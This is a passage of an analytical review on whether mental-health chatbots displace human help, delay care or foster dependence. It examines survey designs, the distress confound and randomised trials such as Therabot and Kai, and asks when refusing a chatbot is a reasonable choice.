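A survey comparing chatbot users with non-users would not settle whether chatbots replace conversations with other people. Suppose users talked more to friends and family, and both groups were equally likely to seek professional help. The first result might only mean that people who like to talk about their problems do so with everyone, including a chatbot. The second would be harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how distressed each group was. If both were equally distressed, it would suggest that chatbots were not replacing professional help.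 If chatbot users were more distressed, they would be expected to seek more help, so an equal rate could hide some people who had settled for the chatbot.

Vecchione and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues on affirming chatbots as showing that sustained exposure to sycophantic AI partly displaced close relationships as people's preferred source of advice. A change in where people prefer to get advice does not show that they stopped contacting friends and family.

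#### Delay needs a date

None of these surveys measured whether chatbots delayed care. That would require knowing when users would have sought professional help without a chatbot, and how long they would then have waited. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the US in 2025. People who talk to ChatGPT while waiting for an appointment they have already booked have not delayed their care, but those who feel just well enough after each conversation to put off booking may delay it by half a year.

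Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed kept using chatbots even though they knew the risks, including dependency and one-sided validation. This isn't an intent error if they have no better option. One interviewee said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

Some of the interviews suggest that questionnaires might miss substitution because people who never decided to confide in a chatbot can't easily say whom they would have confided in otherwise. Most participants began with practical tasks such as work or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One could not remember how this had started, and noticed it only when wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting.

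A trial could measure directly whether chatbots delay care. Researchers could recruit people who have symptoms but have not yet booked an appointment, encourage a random half to use a chatbot, and use clinic records to find when each person first sees a professional. If the encouraged half saw professionals later, that would show that the chatbot caused the delay. Researchers could also collect usefulness ratings after a week to see whether the people who valued the chatbot most put off booking. This would be weaker evidence, because people who rated the chatbot low might have booked sooner anyway.

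### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to follow chatbot users over time is a 2025 project by OpenAI and MIT. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes the project's survey of roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users, its analysis of conversations with the voice version, and its randomised trial, in which 981 people used different versions of the chatbot for 28 days.

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports findings suggesting that ChatGPT may ease loneliness. But use was also associated with less contact with other people and greater dependence on the chatbot, especially among participants who spent more time chatting.

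This last finding is weaker evidence than the word "randomised" suggests. Participants were randomly assigned a version of ChatGPT, but they had a say in how long they chatted, so comparing heavy with light users is much like comparing them in an ordinary survey. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might start chatting for an hour a night instead of ten minutes, and end the month lonelier and more attached to the chatbot than the other participants. His hours of chatting would correlate with his loneliness even if every conversation had made him feel a little less alone.

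The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so changes over the four weeks could have come from the season or from taking part in a study. A month of assigned conversations may not resemble how people use a chatbot by choice. Comparing versions avoids these problems because both groups take part during the same month, but it can only show whether one version is worse than another.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots as companions, reports similarly mixed results from a randomised study lasting several weeks. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more emotional reliance and loneliness, while other patterns of use were associated with short-term relief. The review concludes that outcomes depend on how people use a chatbot and how vulnerable they are, as well as on whether they have access to one. That is plausible, but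 vulnerability may also be part of the reason some people use chatbots heavily or for emotional expression.

### Distress as a cause of both use and dependence

A lonely or depressed person has more reason to use a chatbot, find it useful and miss it when it is gone. Distress could therefore make perceived usefulness and dependence rise together even if neither affects the other.

Several findings fit this explanation. Dagnino and colleagues report that depression correlated positively with compulsive AI use in all four studies that examined the link, and that loneliness consistently accompanied emotional dependence. They stress that the direction of causation is unclear. Diel and colleagues cite earlier research in which depression predicted later problematic chatbot use. This is better evidence because later chatbot use can't have caused earlier depression, but a third factor, such as losing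 a job, could still have caused both.

Distress alone could easily account for the German result, the .21 correlation Diel and colleagues found between rated usefulness and frequency of use. If two things are connected only through a common cause, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that cause. If distress correlated .5 with both rated usefulness and frequency of use, those two would correlate .25, slightly more than the study found.

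Distress is a poor explanation for the .778 correlation between usefulness and dependence in Liu's survey, since it would have to correlate about .88 with both. Overlapping questions are a more likely reason. Distress doesn't fit the Saudi correlation of −.45 well either. It would have to make women use AI much more and be much less willing to see a professional, although it gives them more need of one. A preference for coping alone explains that result more naturally. Alissa measured distress, and the average score was moderate, but left it out of the regression.

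Distress and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. For example, a lonely woman might talk to a chatbot on Friday night instead of going to a colleague's party. She feels better that evening but makes no new friends, so she is just as lonely the next Friday. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises a survey of 404 chatbot users in which problematic use statistically linked longer sessions to greater loneliness. This cycle would produce that pattern, but so would loneliness that came first and led to both the long sessions and the problematic use. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measured everything at one time.

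Researchers could tell these accounts apart by asking the same people every week how distressed they are, how useful they find the chatbot and how hard they would find it to go without. If perceived usefulness itself increases dependence, then at a given level of distress, a person who rates the chatbot as more useful than she usually does should become more dependent in the following weeks. If distress increases dependence instead, hers should rise after more distressing weeks, however useful she finds the chatbot.

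### Attachment and addiction

Calling users "attached" or "addicted" overstates the current evidence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement instead.

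Researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that people can become addicted to chatbots. Dagnino and colleagues point out that most scales take their criteria from gambling, gaming or social media addiction, including tolerance, withdrawal and loss of control. A person who says she would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT gets a point for withdrawal, though she might feel the same way without her glasses. To show an addiction, researchers would have to find that people lose control of their use and that it harms their work, health or relationships, but many of the scales measure frequency or preference instead.

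Some users may be in trouble despite the lack of proof. A man who can't sleep until he has talked to the companion app Replika, for example, has a problem whether or not psychiatrists would call it an addiction. In a survey of 123 Replika users, also described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, those who rated the relationship more highly reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The respondents came from social media groups for companion chatbots, which probably attract the most devoted users.

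An acceptance survey would record that both this man and someone who enjoys Replika but could delete it tomorrow find the app useful. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes studying what happens when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, and whether difficulty adapting predicts lasting distress or interference with daily life. The paper presents this as a hypothesis. Researchers who already had people's usefulness ratings could test it when a company retires a model or has a long outage, by recording which users sleep badly, call a friend or hardly notice.

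## When people reject a chatbot that might help

Someone who refuses to try a chatbot avoids over-relying on it but may miss help she needs. Her refusal is disuse only if using the chatbot would have left her better off than what she did instead. That excludes cases where the chatbot wouldn't have helped, where she found equally good help elsewhere, or where the drawbacks of using it would have outweighed the benefits. Low acceptance in a survey is therefore weak evidence of disuse unless there is also evidence that the chatbot works.

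### Trials of therapy chatbots

The largest benefits were in a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on expert-curated therapy dialogues. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot users improved by an average of 6.13 points and the waiting-list group by 2.63. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, by 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations.

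Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but some of that would have happened without Therabot. By the eight-week follow-up, people on the waiting list had improved a little over half as much as Therabot users. If the changes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Therabot user had about a two-in-three chance of improving more in the first four weeks than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list.

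Participants knew which group they were in, and people who answer an advertisement for such a trial are probably open to AI. Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot, and someone at risk of suicide who refuses an unsupervised one may be making a sound decision.

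Three randomised trials published in 2026 used the same depression questionnaire. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared group therapy, a waiting list and Kai, a chatbot that draws on several kinds of therapy, among 977 distressed Israeli students over 12 weeks. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot, among 147 adults over three weeks. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared the app Limbic Care with a digital workbook that taught the same exercises. This six-week trial analysed data from 531 adults and came from the company that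 makes the app.

| Chatbot | Alternative | Extra improvement with the chatbot (PHQ-9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 |
| Kai | Waiting list | 1.9 |
| Kai | Group therapy | 0.7 (not significant after correction) |
| ChatMind | No chatbot | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT | No chatbot | 2.5 |
| Limbic Care | Workbook | 0.0 |

How much a person loses by rejecting a chatbot depends on what she does instead. If she has low mood and does nothing, she may miss two or three points of improvement. If she turns down Limbic Care and uses the workbook, she loses nothing on average, even though participants spent an hour with the app and only 16 minutes with the workbook. Group therapy did little for the Israeli students, whose anxiety rose as much as that of students on the waiting list, so Kai's results against it are weak evidence of how chatbots compare with good therapy.

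There is also little evidence that purpose-built chatbots relieve symptoms better than general ones. ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by only 0.2 points, but more than a third of participants dropped out, and the trial could have missed a two-point advantage for either chatbot. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot with 45 students, found no significant differences in self-reported outcomes between a purpose-built mindfulness chatbot, a general chatbot and a web page. So someone with mild symptoms who refuses one kind of chatbot but uses the other is not obviously making a mistake.

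Pooled results are more modest than Therabot's. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes an analysis of 18 trials in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. Those trials date from 2016 to 2024, so some of the chatbots are much older than current language models. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression (0.40) but almost none on anxiety (0.03), so a person who declines such a chatbot for anxiety may lose very little.

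### Who declines

In London, researchers invited 625 patients who were waiting for talking therapy to join a trial of the chatbot Wysa, and only 99 agreed. The trial gives no reason to think the other 526 were mistaken, although turning down free support on this scale looks like disuse. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports almost identical average changes in depression with Wysa (2.62 points) and without it (2.59). Some patients may also have objected to taking part in research rather than to the chatbot. Refusing may still have been a mistake, because the researchers randomised 76 patients and lost touch with 30, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

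Reluctance is also common among people who haven't been offered a chatbot. In an August 2025 YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,502 US adults, 11% were open to using AI tools for mental health and 49% were reluctant. Only 4% said they had ever used one. Pew later found a higher share, one in ten, using chatbots for emotional support, perhaps because many people don't think of ChatGPT as a mental-health tool.

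Only 8% trusted the tools to give accurate and helpful recommendations, so at least 3% of adults must have been open to using them without trusting them. The worry about overreliance applies to this group, though some of them may have been neutral rather than distrustful. Many times more people were reluctant to use the tools.

Patients and clinicians are about as lukewarm about therapy chatbots as the general public. Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn (2026), in *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, surveyed 658 clinicians, 451 patients and 520 people chosen to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, average acceptance of therapy chatbots was 2.86 among clinicians, 2.89 among patients and 2.98 in the population sample. Acceptance of video therapy with a human averaged 3.81 across all three groups.

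Clinicians, patients and members of the public all thought chatbots convenient, with average ratings between 3.5 and 3.8. They expected chatbots to provide poor therapy (about 2.5) and even less human connection (2.0 to 2.2). Clinicians found chatbots less convenient and harder to use than the other two groups did. But which group someone belonged to explained less than half a percent of the variation in acceptance, while a favourable attitude to AI in general explained about 19%. Like the pasteurization-plant operators who favoured or avoided automation, many people may be judging AI as a whole rather than what a particular chatbot could do for them.

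Most of the patients had a good reason to be unenthusiastic, since 88% were already in therapy. A patient who is happy with her therapist probably doesn't miss much by ignoring a chatbot.

### Performance, privacy and human contact

YouGov also asked what worried people about these tools, and respondents could choose several concerns. The most common was a lack of human understanding or emotional nuance (53%), followed by inaccurate or harmful advice (50%), privacy or data security (49%), a lack of empathy (42%), and generic or impersonal output (35%). YouGov asked about concerns rather than reasons for refusing, so people who chose any of these might still use a chatbot.

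Each kind of concern can justify refusing a chatbot, and each can also be misplaced.

| Concern | When refusing is reasonable | When refusing is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The chatbot would help less than the alternative | The person underestimates the chatbot or overestimates the alternative |
| Privacy | The likely harm from exposure outweighs the help | The person overestimates the risk, and the help is worth the real one |
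| Human contact | The person wants someone to know and care, and can find someone | The person wrongly expects a chatbot's reply to be no comfort, or has nobody to turn to |

Some survey answers could belong in more than one row. A man who worries about "lack of human understanding" may expect a chatbot to misread his sarcasm, a belief about performance that a demonstration could change. Or he may want another person to know what he is going through, which no improvement in the chatbot would provide.

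When people explain their objections at length, those objections often depend on the circumstances. *A bridge, not a destination* (Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga, 2026) examines 7,949 comments on ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. Commenters valued AI where human care was missing or too expensive. They objected that it was too quick to validate people, could not reproduce a real meeting with a therapist, and might let companies profit from what users disclosed. People who comment on such videos do not represent the general public, but their reasoning suggests that someone might refuse a chatbot when a therapist is available and accept one when facing a six-month wait.

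### The same message with a different label

Experiments that vary the author label on a supportive message can separate what people think of the message from what they think of its author. In one, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply written by a person or an AI, with a label that sometimes named the wrong one. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI-written. The two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports.

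Rubin and colleagues (2025) used only AI-written replies but labelled some of them as human. Participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic. Among people who believed that a human had written the reply, those who suspected more AI editing rated it less empathetic.

Labels seem to matter less to onlookers. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe research in which outside observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies from trained crisis responders, regardless of how the replies were labelled. Observers are judging a piece of writing, but a person in distress may also care who wrote it.

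Wenger and colleagues then let people choose between human and AI replies in four experiments with 691 participants. In the first three, people imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the fourth, they described experiences from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond. People chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher for empathy and for making them feel heard.

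The size of that advantage depended on who wrote the human replies. AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human ones. The gap shrank to about 0.2 when the human replies were selected for quality, some of them written by crisis responders. It was 0.26 when strangers responded to participants' own experiences. None of the humans was a friend or a therapist, so the experiments don't show that people would feel more comforted by a chatbot than by someone who knows them. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have picked AI for situations that suited it.

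### Is preferring a person a mistake?

These choices resemble an intent error, in which someone knows which option performs better but chooses the other. The students who bet on their own record in the camouflage experiments had an agreed measure of success, since each correct decision was worth 50 cents. Wenger and colleagues' participants rated how comforted and cared for a reply made them feel, but those ratings weren't an agreed measure of success, because a person may also want somebody to have read her story and been moved by it.

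A widow who receives a beautiful letter of condolence may value it less after learning that the sender's assistant wrote it. Her reaction is reasonable because the letter, though just as well written, is now weaker evidence that the sender was thinking of her. An AI label gives the same kind of information, so people can reasonably feel less heard after reading one.

People can therefore prefer human care without misjudging a chatbot's accuracy. A woman could believe that a chatbot gives good advice 95% of the time and her brother 70% of the time, and still talk to her brother because she wants him to know that she is struggling. Better evidence about the chatbot's accuracy would give her no reason to change her mind. Such evidence would be a good reason to choose the chatbot if she were asking about a drug interaction, because her brother's affection doesn't make his answer any safer.

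Some researchers, including Inzlicht and Cameron, have argued that whether an AI's empathy is real matters less than whether the recipient feels comforted. On that view, a person loses something if she chooses a human reply when an AI reply would make her feel better. She may have expected the AI reply to feel hollow, which would be an appraisal error that experience should correct. If people chose AI more often as they read more of its replies, their initial expectations were likely mistaken, whereas a steady preference for humans would suggest that they value hearing from a person.

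Participants may also have rated the AI replies too highly. They thought more effort had gone into those replies, and they felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human. If so, some of the comfort came from an impression of care that participants would not endorse on reflection, and choosing the human was the better-informed decision.

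### Refusing a reliable tool because of privacy

A father in a custody dispute, for example, could use a chatbot to cope with panic attacks. He might value the relief at £200 but think there is a 1% chance that his messages will reach the other side's lawyer and cost him £50,000. His expected loss would be £500, so he would do better to refuse, even if every reply were correct. A more helpful chatbot could make the problem worse by encouraging him to write more.

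If the true risk is 0.1%, the expected loss is only £50 and his refusal is a mistake. But he has misjudged how the company handles data, not how reliable the chatbot is, so clinical trial evidence wouldn't correct him. A researcher who considered only symptoms would record disuse in both cases. In the Australian survey, privacy concerns also predicted lower intention to use ChatGPT for mental health, but such surveys can't show whether those concerns are well founded or exaggerated.

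A person may also object to a company profiting from her distress, even if her conversations stay private. This objection rests on her values rather than a prediction, and she loses little by refusing the chatbot if a paper workbook would help her as much.

### Who loses most by refusing

People who judge a chatbot by how useful it seems can as easily avoid one that would help as rely on one when they shouldn't. In YouGov's survey, 92% of adults had not used an AI tool for mental health, so most people's opinions of how useful these tools are are guesses. Far more people were reluctant to use one than open to it, so if the tools work and nothing better is available, wrong guesses among the general public probably lead to more people missing out on help than using a chatbot when they shouldn't.

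People can still underestimate a chatbot after trying it. Among the Israeli students, average anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 on the waiting list, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from preventing deterioration. A student whose anxiety stayed the same might conclude that Kai was useless and delete it, because she couldn't see how much worse she would have felt without it.

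In the same trial, students who were lonely, had little social support or felt insecure in relationships improved more than others. Very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely, and their greater use statistically accounted for their larger reduction in anxiety. Lonely people who have no therapist and few friends to call may therefore lose the most by refusing a chatbot. Heavy use is also most worrying in this group, since loneliness often accompanies emotional dependence on chatbots. A lonely man who avoids chatbots because he fears he would stop seeing people may be missing out on real relief, but his fear has some basis.

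It is unknown whether reluctant people would benefit as much as volunteers. The students in the Kai trial had asked for support, and Kuta and colleagues found that participants with a more favourable attitude to AI were more likely to stay in the study. A sceptic who agreed to try a chatbot might use it only twice and gain nothing. Researchers could find out by recruiting people who say they would never use a chatbot and paying a random half of them to try one for a month. Without such a trial, the average benefit among volunteers is a poor estimate of how much any particular person has missed by refusing.
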